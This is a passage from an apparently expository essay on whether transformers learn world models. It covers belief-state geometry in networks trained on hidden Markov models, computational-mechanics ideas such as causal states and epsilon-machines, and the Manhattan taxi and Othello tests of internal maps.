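The longer ago a token appeared, the less information it gives the observer about the current state. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction from a token n steps back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The network's attention to earlier tokens fell off at almost exactly this rate, whatever the tokens were.

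Adding corrections only approximates Bayes' rule. A fifth A in a row should hardly change a belief that is already close to certain, but a sum gives it the same weight as if it had come after a B. The second half of the layer, which works on each position separately, transforms the intermediate pattern into the correct fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues could describe the result of this step but not the exact function behind it.

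Their account also predicts that a single attention head isn't enough when x is above ⅓, which would be hard to guess otherwise. At these values the machine usually leaves its state, and 1 − 3x is negative. Evidence that the machine was in the first state one step ago therefore counts against its being there now, while the same evidence from two steps ago counts in favor. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't follow this alternation. Networks with one head did predict worse in these cases, and adding a second head fixed the problem, with the two heads pushing in opposite directions.

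The formula fits best when each state prints its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, which makes the letters fairly unreliable evidence of the state. In the 2024 experiment the figure was 85% and the network had four layers, so the details may not apply there.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar network as predicting from a finite window of tokens, without mentioning beliefs. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, they trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state hidden Markov model and found that attention collected the last several tokens into a form that a linear probe could read. The output weights then closely matched the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. But the sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found is also a weighted sum over recent tokens, so for simple machines the belief and finite-window descriptions may be of nearly the same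 calculation. RRXOR is a more informative case, because no weighted sum of bits gives their XOR.

### Worlds made of several parts

A belief over n hidden states needs n − 1 dimensions. Mess3 has three hidden states, so its beliefs need two dimensions. In a board game, the hidden states would be the possible positions, which far outnumber the 512 dimensions of Othello-GPT's residual stream. Shai and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and concluded that a network trained on board games must represent its beliefs in compressed form.

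A model can compress belief states by keeping a separate belief about each part of the world. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small machines side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens. There were 432 possible tokens, and their labels did not show that each had five parts. Each machine had a three-dimensional state, so a belief about the whole combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would take 5 × 2 = 10.

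The trained network used close to the smaller number of dimensions. Eleven accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, down from about 100 before training, although the network had room for many more. The beliefs about the five machines occupied directions nearly at right angles to one another. Larger networks gave similar results.

Keeping a separate belief about each machine loses no information when the machines run independently. Another experiment created a case where it does, by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise. If the part of a token that should come from one machine looks very unlikely, the whole token is probably noise, and the observer should trust the other four parts less too. This links the beliefs about the machines. At every noise level, the networks still used roughly ten dimensions early in training and added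 more only later, perhaps because separate beliefs are easier to learn.

In Othello, a probe that reads each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" needs two dimensions per square, or 128 for the board, which fits easily in the model's 512 dimensions. An observer who has heard the whole game knows what is on every square, so describing their beliefs about the board one square at a time loses nothing. For someone who joined at move 20, that description would lose information, because their uncertainty about one disc would be tied to their uncertainty about its neighbours.

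However, the experiment doesn't help with Nisan's objection, because for each of the five machines, the belief again corresponds one to one with the odds for that machine's next output.

Several results suggest that this geometry isn't specific to transformers. Keenan Pepper found the 2024 geometry in recurrent networks soon after the post appeared. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that the geometry was largely independent of the type of network. They also extended the result to generalised hidden Markov models, whose states needn't be probabilities and which can describe some processes that no finite ordinary model can. The five-machine experiment gave less clean results with recurrent networks. Their activations spread over more dimensions as the networks grew, but a linear map could still recover all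 five beliefs.

### Beliefs in ordinary text

Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English, so for real text there are no correct beliefs to fit a probe to. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to the text. A language model wrote ordinary documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, each of which slightly changed its word choice. The active direction followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring, staying the same for about 20 tokens on average before moving to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text.

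Jerpelea could calculate the ideal observer's belief at every token from the known chain and each direction's effect on the writer's word probabilities. A linear probe on the new network explained about half of the variation in that belief (R² = 0.49). The probe's best guess at the active direction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

Most of this success doesn't depend on having learned the chain. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents. It had learned to recognise the eight directions from the words but had never encountered the ring. The 0.08 gap between the two is the better measure of how much the first network gained from knowing how the hidden state moves. As expected, the gap disappeared in the opening stretch of each document, before the direction first changed,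 because knowing the moves doesn't help there.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, without first planting any belief structure in it. Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity filled out a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs over three or more states would. Three unrelated features can also form a triangle, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed, and none of the three comparison groups built from random features did.

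One of the five seemed to distinguish third-person, first-person and second-person text. Nobody knows what the correct probabilities would be at each word, so it is hard to establish that this is a belief about who is speaking. Levinson presents the result as preliminary and suggests that progress needs text with reliable labels for such variables.

### Whether the network uses its beliefs

When the original Mess3 and RRXOR results came out, nobody had shown that the networks use the beliefs they represent to make predictions. Shai and colleagues write that they tested whether the network represents the beliefs, but did not directly test whether it performs Bayesian updates. One of the first commenters asked whether changing the belief in the residual stream would change the network's predictions to match. The Othello researchers had already run the equivalent test by changing their network's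 representation of the board.

Mess3 would be a poor place to try editing a belief. Its beliefs are rescaled next-token probabilities, so editing one in the last layer could amount to editing the output. In RRXOR, one could change the belief from "the first bit was 0" to "the first bit was 1". The odds for the next bit should stay even, and the effect should appear only in the prediction after that. The edit might still fail for an uninteresting reason, since later positions can attend to the original first bit instead of the edited belief.

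Piotrowski and colleagues come closer to a causal account, because they worked out from the weights how attention builds the halfway pattern, and the learned attention matched their equations. This shows how the network produces a belief-like quantity, but not whether altering that quantity changes the prediction. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that requires both kinds of evidence in networks trained on known processes. A proposed set of states must reproduce how the process moves between states, on data not used to find them, and editing a state must change the predictions in the expected way.

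Results in existing language models are mixed. Levinson pushed Gemma's activations towards different corners of the shapes and used another model to judge whether the text changed to match. The group for first, second and third person scored highest, at 0.42, but one of the random groups reached 0.36, and Levinson states that there is "no causal proof of belief-state tracking".

Dai and colleagues found clearer effects when they prompted existing language models with long strings from a hidden Markov model. With enough context, the language models' predictions approached those of an observer who knew the hidden Markov model's true probabilities. A small number of directions in the activations carried information about how the language models were predicting, and editing them changed the predictions. But a probe could also have read the same information from earlier layers, where the later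 computation bypassed it. No single method explained the language models' behaviour on every hidden Markov model, and only one of the three methods that remained plausible keeps a running belief. The edits therefore don't show that language models generally predict by updating a belief.

The most direct edit of a belief comes from a task with no hidden Markov model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies a language model that makes recommendations and learns from feedback. The experimenters blended a vector representing a particular belief half and half into the residual stream across eight layers, from the feedback through the next 32 tokens. This changed the model's recommendations, whereas a random vector blended in the same way had almost no effect.

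## Whether any token data can be written as a hidden Markov model

Shai and colleagues treat all token data as the output of some hidden Markov model, even English text, for which nobody chose one. A proof of only a few lines justifies this mathematically. But the proof relies on such weak assumptions about the data that it also covers a table of memorised answers.

### One state for every history

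Let every possible history be a separate hidden state. The machine starts in the state for the empty history. From the state for history h, it prints token x with probability P(x | h) and moves to the state for hx, which is the same history with x added at the end. The probability that it prints the string x₁x₂…xₙ is then

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, this equals the probability of that string in the original data. The next state depends only on the current state and the new token, because the current state contains all the earlier tokens. The machine is therefore a hidden Markov model, and the construction works for any distribution over strings.

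Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove a version of this for agents that act as well as observe, and compare the result to Funes, a Borges character who cannot forget anything. If the agent only observes, their machines reduce to hidden Markov models. Their definition of a world model requires the current output to depend on the past only through the current state and action. It doesn't require the states to have the Markov property, so the next state can depend on much earlier ones. Their proof shows that adding the Markov property excludes no data.

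The result means researchers can use belief states and Bayesian updating for any token data without first checking whether the data are "Markov". But the hidden Markov model has a separate state for each string, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of just ten tokens. The states also aren't hidden in any useful sense, since anyone who has read the tokens knows which state the model is in.

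A lookup table that lists the next-token probabilities for each history is this same machine written out in full. The tic-tac-toe table that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg didn't want to call a model of the game therefore satisfies the theorem as well as anything else does.

Another problem is that the theorem concerns a probability distribution, whereas a training set is a finite sample. Most long strings of English occur only once in any collection of text. A machine built from the raw counts would mostly reproduce its training documents, and it would make no prediction after a sentence that wasn't in them. The existence of a hidden Markov model therefore doesn't explain how a network handles new sentences.

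### A coin with a hidden clock

Even when a small hidden Markov model fits the data, it is never the only one that does. The simplest model of a fair coin has one state, which outputs heads or tails with probability ½ each and returns to itself. A second model alternates between two states, Day and Night, and tosses a fair coin in each. Both models give every string of n tosses probability 1/2ⁿ, so no amount of data could distinguish them. The same is true of a model that cycles through a thousand states and tosses a fair coin in each.

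In the AXRP podcast episode *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Shai said that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and that different models make different questions easy to answer. Computational mechanics calls each of these models a presentation of the same process.

Suppose the clock always starts at Day. It then depends only on whether the token's position is odd or even. A transformer keeps track of position, so a probe might well recover the "hidden state" for reasons that have nothing to do with learning to predict the coin.

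The clock is easy to remove, because Day and Night lead to the same predictions and we can merge them. Other redundant states are harder. Imagine data in which every string is either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. One machine has two states, Zeros and Ones, and starts in either with probability ½. Another has a third state, Undecided, where it always starts. From there it prints a 0 and moves to Zeros, or prints a 1 and moves to Ones. Both machines produce the same strings, so we can't tell from the strings whether the outcome was settled before the first token or by it.

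Merging can't turn the three-state machine into the two-state one, because no two of its three states make the same predictions. Undecided is still redundant, because its predictions are the average of the other two states' predictions. Rosas and colleagues point out that merging misses this kind of redundancy, so two different machines can produce the same data even when neither can be shrunk by merging. They knew of no general algorithm for finding the smallest machine for given data.

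### Causal states

Computational mechanics has a standard way to choose among all these machines. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, start from histories instead of hidden states. Two histories h and h′ belong together when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

The resulting groups are the process's causal states. One can find them in stages, first grouping histories that give the same probabilities for the next token, then splitting those groups by the probabilities they give for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on.

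The zero-one-random machine has seven causal states, one for each row of the table of beliefs in the previous section. Grouping pasts by the odds of the next digit alone gives five groups. The group in which 0 and 1 are equally likely splits into three when the digit after that is also considered, which brings the total to seven. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) uses "transient" for the four states that an observer passes through at most once and "recurrent" for the three that keep coming back.

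The current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, a property that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls unifilarity. If two histories are in the same causal state, every future has the same probability after either one, including the futures that begin with a token x. The two histories therefore still share a causal state after x is added to both. The causal states and their transition probabilities form a hidden Markov model called the ε-machine (epsilon-machine).

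The Markov property follows from how the histories are grouped, and the definition neither assumes it nor mentions hidden states. This is what Riechers meant when he told Filan that hidden Markov models "turn out to be the answer to a particular question", namely what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Any process could have generated the data, provided that the hidden Markov model is allowed infinitely many states.

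Shalizi and Crutchfield assumed a stationary process, one whose statistics don't change over time. Games of Othello are not stationary, since they start from a fixed board and come to an end. We can still group finite histories by their futures, and Riechers adds that belief updating doesn't need stationarity. *Topology, Convergence, and Reconstruction of Predictive States* (2021) keeps the stationarity assumption but defines predictive states even for processes that nobody has described with a hidden Markov model, including some with real-valued observations.

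### What minimality settles

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a set of states by its statistical complexity, the average number of bits needed to record the current state:

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The plain coin has a complexity of 0 bits. Adding the Day and Night clock raises it to 1 bit, and adding a thousand-state clock instead raises it to about 10 bits, though the data stay the same.

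They prove that causal states predict the future as well as the whole past does, and that no equally good summary of the past has a lower complexity. Suppose a summary puts two histories that call for different predictions into one state. It must then use a blend of the two predictions for both histories, which is less accurate than predicting from each separately. An equally good summary can therefore only split causal states, not combine histories from different ones, and splitting increases the complexity. They also prove that any summary that predicts equally well and has the same complexity must have the same states, up to relabeling, except on histories that have probability zero.

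This settles the question about the clock. It also means that observers with different theories of what is hidden can reach the same model. Rosas and colleagues show that taking an ideal observer's beliefs over any valid set of hidden states, and merging those that lead to the same predictions, always gives the same minimal machine.

But the theorem compares only summaries of the past, and a machine that generates the data can be smaller. The all-zeros-or-all-ones process has three causal states, including one for the empty history, but two hidden states are enough to generate it. Mess3 is more extreme, with three hidden states and infinitely many beliefs. In both cases, the smallest predictor gives the wrong count of the states the world really has.

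The word "causal" in "causal state" could also mislead. Shalizi and Crutchfield use causality in an "extremely weak sense", roughly that one kind of event regularly follows another. They don't claim that changing a causal state would change anything in the world.

In Othello with random legal moves, transpositions lead to the same causal state, as one would hope. Still, the causal state isn't quite the board. Every finished game has the same future, which is no further moves, so all finished games share one causal state regardless of who won. More generally, once a disc can no longer affect which moves are legal, its colour drops out. A probe that reads the full board right up to the end of the game is finding more than the minimum needed for prediction. (Absolute colours drop out too, because only "mine" and "yours" affect which moves are legal.)

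The theorem also does not require a network to store only the minimum needed for prediction. Riechers told Filan that for neural networks the ε-machine matters less than the full process of belief updating.

### A tally that nobody keeps

The writer Gwern has argued that talk of "states" is misleading here, and that networks learn sufficient statistics instead. The example is a coin of unknown bias. A network can best predict the next toss by keeping a tally of heads and tails. But nothing in the world records this tally, and the coin's physical condition is the same after a hundred tosses as after none. It would therefore be a mistake to find the tally in a network's activations and call it the state of the world.

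Suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After h heads and t tails,

P(next toss is heads) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the tally is a sufficient statistic. The probability the formula gives for heads on the next toss is not sufficient by itself. It is ½ after one head and one tail, and also after five of each. But one more head raises it to 0.60 in the first case and only to about 0.54 in the second, because five of each is stronger evidence that the coin is roughly fair. Each tally is therefore a different causal state, and there are infinitely many.

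Gwern's example doesn't escape the hidden Markov description, though. Let the hidden state be the coin's bias θ, which never changes. (This takes a continuum of hidden states, but a bag containing two kinds of coin would make the same point with two.) After h heads and t tails, the observer's belief about θ is proportional to

θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ

The tally is shorthand for this belief. So the network represents what computational mechanics calls a belief about a state of the world, and Gwern is right that this is different from a state of the world itself.

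Whether the tally is part of the world also depends on which world produced the data. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After r red draws and b black ones, the urn holds r + 1 red balls out of r + b + 2, so the probability of drawing red next is the same as the probability of heads above. Every string of draws therefore has the same probability as the matching string of tosses. The urn has no fixed bias, and its tally is a physical fact that anyone could check by counting the balls. A tally would be equally useful to a network trained on either kind of data, and it would be impossible to determine from the strings which world they came from.

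It is therefore safer to say that the network learns a sufficient statistic, because this is true in both worlds. It is also less informative, because the complete list of tosses is a sufficient statistic too. To claim that the network does more than remember the tosses, a researcher has to show that it discards what doesn't matter, such as their order.

### States made of predictions

Predictive state representations describe the state without hidden variables, as a list of probabilities for possible future observations. The approach goes back to work by Littman, Sutton and Singh in 2001, and *Predictive State Representations* (2012) develops it as a theory of dynamical systems.

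The zero-one-random machine again makes a good example. Let p be the probability that the next digit is 0, and q the probability that the digit after it is 0. These are the last two columns of the table in the previous section. If the next digit turns out to be 0, the new values are

p′ = (p + 2q − 1) / 3p

q′ = (1 + 2p − 2q) / 6p

A similar pair of formulas covers a 1. Before any digits, p and q are both ½, and after a 0 the formulas make them both ⅓, as in the table. Someone could use these rules to predict every future string correctly without knowing about Zero, One and Random.

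Two numbers are enough because of a pattern in the probabilities. Imagine a huge table with a column for every history and a row for every future, where each entry is the probability of that future after that history. For this machine, every column is a weighted sum of just three of them. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) uses the weights themselves as the state, following earlier work by Herbert Jaeger. A matrix for each token then updates the weights. (The three weights add up to one, which leaves two free numbers.)

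Jaeger's observable operator models have the same form as a hidden Markov model, with a starting vector and one matrix per token, except that the entries may be negative as long as every string gets a valid probability. They are also called generalised hidden Markov models, which Riechers, Elliott and Shai studied. *Process Dimension of Classical and Non-Commutative Processes* (2011) notes that any hidden Markov model with n states can be written as an observable operator model with n dimensions. The smallest observable operator model is unique up to a change of coordinates and can be much smaller than any hidden Markov model for the same data.

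The experiments on belief states fit a linear probe to beliefs over the states of one chosen hidden Markov model, though infinitely many others would generate the same strings. This choice has a limited effect, because a linear map takes the beliefs over any of these models' states to the state of the smallest observable operator model. The part of the target that matters for prediction is therefore the same for every choice, up to a linear transformation, which doesn't affect whether a linear probe can fit it. Only the rest of the target, such as the coin's clock, is arbitrary.

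Rosas and colleagues stress that allowing negative "probabilities" makes a model harder to interpret. A state with a negative "probability" isn't a condition the world could be in, and one can't simulate such a model by moving it from state to state. The most compact description of the data may therefore look nothing like a world.

### A process with no finite hidden Markov model

Jaeger also found a process, the probability clock, that has a small observable operator model but no finite hidden Markov model. *Learning Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2017) gives a version with two tokens, A and B. Its state is a pair of numbers (u, v) with u² + v² = 1. It prints B with probability 0.64u² and otherwise prints A. After a B, the state resets to (1, 0). After an A, the process multiplies u by 0.6, rotates the pair by 0.6 radians, and rescales it so that u² + v² = 1 again.

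Because B resets everything, the prediction depends only on how many As have appeared since the last B:

| As since the last B | Chance that the next token is A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.99 |

The chance keeps rising and falling for as long as the run lasts, with a cycle of about 5.7 tokens. (Squaring makes this look nonlinear, but if one tracks u², uv and v² instead, the updates are ordinary matrix multiplications, so three dimensions are enough.)

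In a finite hidden Markov model, each A in a long run multiplies the belief by the same matrix, which has no negative entries. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) explains that this forces the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which governs long-run behavior, to be a real number. The predictions must therefore eventually settle down or repeat after a whole number of tokens. The clock does neither, because its cycle never lines up with a whole number of tokens. Geometrically, beliefs over n hidden states always stay inside a shape with n corners. An observable operator model has a finite hidden Markov equivalent only if a shape with finitely many corners can contain its states in the right way.

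The clock can be written as an infinite hidden Markov model with one state for each possible number of As since the last B. This is a slightly simplified version of the history construction. So the claim that any token data can be written as a hidden Markov model holds here only because infinitely many states are allowed. The clock does have a small description, but it isn't a hidden Markov model.

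In practice the difference may be slight. The 2017 paper fitted hidden Markov models with two, four and eight states to data from the clock. Their scores for predictive accuracy rose from about 0.08 to 0.15 and then 0.16, so the second doubling helped much less than the first. And because a transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once, some finite machine will always match the data within its window.

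### When the whole board is one token

Causal states and predictive states don't need hidden variables, but they still need a past and a future. Suppose, for example, that each complete Othello board is a single token. Each of the 64 squares has three possibilities, so the vocabulary has up to 3⁶⁴ tokens, or about 3 × 10³⁰. If we draw the boards independently, every history gives the same probabilities for the future, so there is one causal state and the statistical complexity is zero.

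Shalizi and Crutchfield describe independent draws from a fixed distribution as about as close to "patternless" as mathematics can get. Rosas and colleagues call such a process memoryless and show that a machine with a single constant state generates it. Both statements are correct for independently drawn boards, because there is no pattern from one board to the next.

Yet each board can have a lot of internal structure. The same argument applies to a stream of solved Sudoku grids, where every row, column and box contains each digit once. In terms of causal states, the stream is equivalent to repeated rolls of a very large die with a different grid on each face. Replacing each grid with its own arbitrary serial number would leave the structure of the ε-machine unchanged. The rules of Sudoku affect only which grids can appear, and a theory that treats tokens as bare labels cannot describe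 what those grids have in common.

In the interview with Filan, Shai answers that anyone who trains a transformer eventually has to turn the data into a sequence of tokens. He calls it "fair game" to probe a network for structure unrelated to sequences, such as the colour of the top left corner of a board. But the training data are sequences, and a hidden Markov model is a natural way to describe them. He hoped that this description would eventually explain why some features of the board can be read linearly from the network and others can't.

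### Reading a picture pixel by pixel

Someone still has to choose the order in which a picture's pixels form a sequence, and the causal states depend on that choice. For example, a black-and-white picture of a riverbank and its reflection might have two rows of ten pixels, where the top row is random and the bottom row is an exact copy of it.

If a network receives the top row first and then the bottom row, it has to store all ten pixels of the top row at the halfway point to predict the rest. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, causal states at that point, and 10 bits of memory. If it receives the picture column by column, each pixel is followed immediately by its reflection, so it never has to store more than one pixel. After each complete column, it only has to store how many columns are left.

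The riverbank and the probability of each possible picture are the same in both cases. Only the reading order has changed, and the memory required has fallen from 10 bits to 1. Identifying the world's states with the causal states would therefore imply that changing the reading order changes the world.

Even an ordinary sequence has this problem to some degree, since Shalizi and Crutchfield note that reading a process backwards can change its causal states and its statistical complexity. For a time series, there is at least a good reason to prefer one direction. The approach also suits a row of magnetic spins, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* analyses by treating positions along the row like moments in time. A flat picture has no single natural path through it. Shalizi and Crutchfield list "without spatial extent" among their assumptions, but mention that every path through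 a spatial system can be treated as a time series. In 1999 they thought this worked well for compressing data but were not sure that it captured structure.

One can still force the picture into a hidden Markov model that preserves the scene, by making the hidden state the scene together with a pointer to the next pixel. The scene stays fixed while the pointer moves, just as the coin's bias stayed fixed through all the tosses. The observer's belief about the scene changes with each pixel, and the intermediate beliefs depend on the reading order, but the final belief is the same in any order after the observer has read every pixel. People probably mean this final belief when they say that a network has understood a photograph. The Markov property contributes nothing to it, because only the pointer changes from state to state.

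Any token data can be written as a hidden Markov model, so the weak reading of "presupposes a hidden Markov model" is correct but nearly trivial. A claim about the board in Othello-GPT presupposes such a model only in the sense that it presupposes the chain rule of probability. On the strong reading, a compact set of hidden states lies behind the data and the network tracks it. That doesn't follow from any theorem here and needs evidence about the particular data and network. A photograph or a Sudoku grid arrives all at once, so even the weak reading applies only after somebody picks a reading order, and much of what the resulting states describe will be that order rather than the scene.

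## The Manhattan taxi model: testing outputs against testing internals

A street map is convenient for testing world models because it has a limited number of states that anyone can check. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, studied the directions the networks produced, and concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the most accurate of these networks and found a "highly faithful internal map". Both findings can be right because the two groups mean different things by learning a map.

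### A town with four streets

Suppose a town has four intersections, A, B, C and D, and four one-way streets. From A, a driver can go east to B or northeast to C. From B, the driver can only go north to C, and from C, only north to D, where the road ends. Every ride starts at A.

The routes "east, north" and "northeast" both end at C, so the same moves are legal after both. The route "east" ends at B. North is the only legal move from either B or C, so telling them apart requires looking two moves ahead. A driver can go north twice from B but only once from C.

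John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem in the 1950s. Put two histories in the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If there are finitely many groups, the smallest finite automaton that accepts exactly the legal sequences has one state for each group. In the town, the legal histories fall into four groups, one per intersection. (Causal states come from the same kind of grouping, but with the probabilities of continuations in place of their legality.)

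Vafa and colleagues build their definition on this theorem. A network has recovered the automaton if, for every legal history s that leads to a state q,

continuations the network can generate after s = continuations that are legal from q

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" counts a network as able to generate a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. Two histories must get the same set of continuations exactly when they lead to the same state.

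They prove that a network meets this definition exactly when the tokens it allows at every step are the legal ones. But a network can be right about the next token nearly all the time without having nearly recovered the world. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board. The tests therefore have to cover continuations longer than one token.

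The definition can't be stated without sequences, because it refers only to histories and what may follow them. It wouldn't apply to a network that counts the streets in an aerial photograph of the town, since there would be no continuations to compare. The definition assumes less than a hidden Markov model in one respect, since it ignores how likely each legal move is, but it still requires the world to be a finite automaton.

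### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa explained the choice of subject in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*: "We needed test beds where we know what the world model is." The Manhattan map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues took starting points and destinations from real taxi records and constructed the routes between them in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths (to imitate traffic), and as random walks.

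Each training sequence listed an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and a token marking the end of the ride. Each state of the automaton combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination, because the ride may end only at the destination. The automaton has about 21 million states, although the streets are the same in all of them.

The networks did well by the usual measures. Their most probable next move was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. Given a new origin and destination, the network trained on shortest paths found a true shortest path 97% of the time.

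Vafa and colleagues then ran two tests based on their definition. In the compression test, they took two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, generated 30 continuations after one, and checked whether the network would also allow them after the other. A single move below the 1% threshold counted as a failure. In the distinction test, they took routes that end in different states and checked whether the network allows different continuations after them. Precision is the share of differences in the network's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces.

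| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network hardly ever confused two places, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently. The same network scored 100% when the compression test covered only the next move.

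These failures matter in practice when the taxi has to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of moves reduced the shortest-path network's share of valid rides from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its rides with 75% of its moves replaced.

They also drew the map that the random-walk network's rides seemed to imply. They kept the real intersections in place and used real streets wherever a ride was legal. When a ride made an illegal move, they added whichever nearby street would make the longest run of later moves legal. The resulting map had streets that left intersections in physically impossible directions and crossed over other streets like flyovers.

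To test whether a few random mistakes could explain this, they took legal rides and randomly changed some of the directions to match the network's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors aren't isolated random mistakes. But the network could still have a good map and sometimes misjudge its location on it. It would then make moves that fit the wrong intersection, and these would produce a different pattern of false streets than random changes would.

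### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to the two Othello networks from the 2022 study. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

The compression score of zero is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the test treats any legal move the model gives less than 1% probability as forbidden. A model that predicts human games well could therefore fail the test, since players may choose a move slightly more than 1% of the time after one opening and slightly less often after another that leads to the same board.

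The detour results are harder to dismiss. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the network's own, only 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the synthetic network. These games are unlike anything in the championship data, so they don't show how well the network represents ordinary positions, but a network that could reliably compute the board from any legal moves would have kept making legal moves.

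The automaton's states also need not be conditions of the world. Vafa and colleagues gave language models a puzzle about three people in three seats, where each statement narrows down who is sitting where. Each state is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible, which is closer to a belief than to a fact about the seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on compression.

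### Looking for the map in the activations

The streets stay the same throughout the taxi data and only the taxi's position changes, so the map should be in the network's weights and the position in its activations.

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 48 layers, each producing 1,600 activations per token. They computed a feature for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. They located the taxi in new rides by finding the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. At the 18th layer, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

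That alone doesn't contradict the 2024 study, whose own linear probe recovered the position 99% of the time. A network could track the taxi's position without representing which streets connect the intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues also tested in two ways whether it represented the streets.

In the steering test, the researchers replaced most of the activations for a short prompt with averages, so that the prompt no longer described a particular ride. They then inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the network a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

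The probing test used a linear map for each compass direction, fitted to predict, from the activations during a ride, the feature of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. For intersections left out of the fitting, the predictions were right 89.2% of the time. With shuffled targets, accuracy was 0.03%.

Successful steering is stronger evidence than successful probing, because steering requires the network itself to get from one intersection to the next, while a probe might partly work out the next intersection on its own. Latitude and longitude can be read from the intersection features with a linear map, so a probe for "north" could partly learn to look for an intersection slightly further north. But steering can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the network represents streets. As a smaller network trained, its top-five steering score fell from 59% to 32% while its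 probing score and its navigation both improved. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as sufficient but not necessary evidence of streets.

They also tested whether the network uses the position it represents. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move west of its destination, and another intersection T is one move south of it. The network should choose east. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the feature for X from the activations, added the feature for T, and checked whether the network chose north instead. In a sample of 200 such cases, this "teleportation" worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the features of random intersections and 0% without an edit. Like the edits to the Othello board, this shows that the output depends on the representation. (Philosophers have proposed similar conditions for representation, which Beckmann and colleagues think the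 network meets.)

The network seems to update its estimate of the taxi's position step by step. Erasing the position features at earlier tokens reduced the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the features for earlier moves left it at 99.0%. The network therefore relies on recent positions instead of adding up all the moves from the start. This is closer to a state that changes with each step than anything researchers found in Othello-GPT, which has to work out the board largely in parallel.

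The taxi needs more than a map to reach its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found two directions in the activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its goal, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Setting this "goal compass" to a new bearing made the taxi head that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%.

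### Where the illegal moves come from

If the map is good, the impossible streets need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to how the network stores intersections. It has features for about 4,500 intersections, but most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. The features therefore overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. A signal for one intersection also partly activates others, but this is usually harmless because the correct signal is much stronger.

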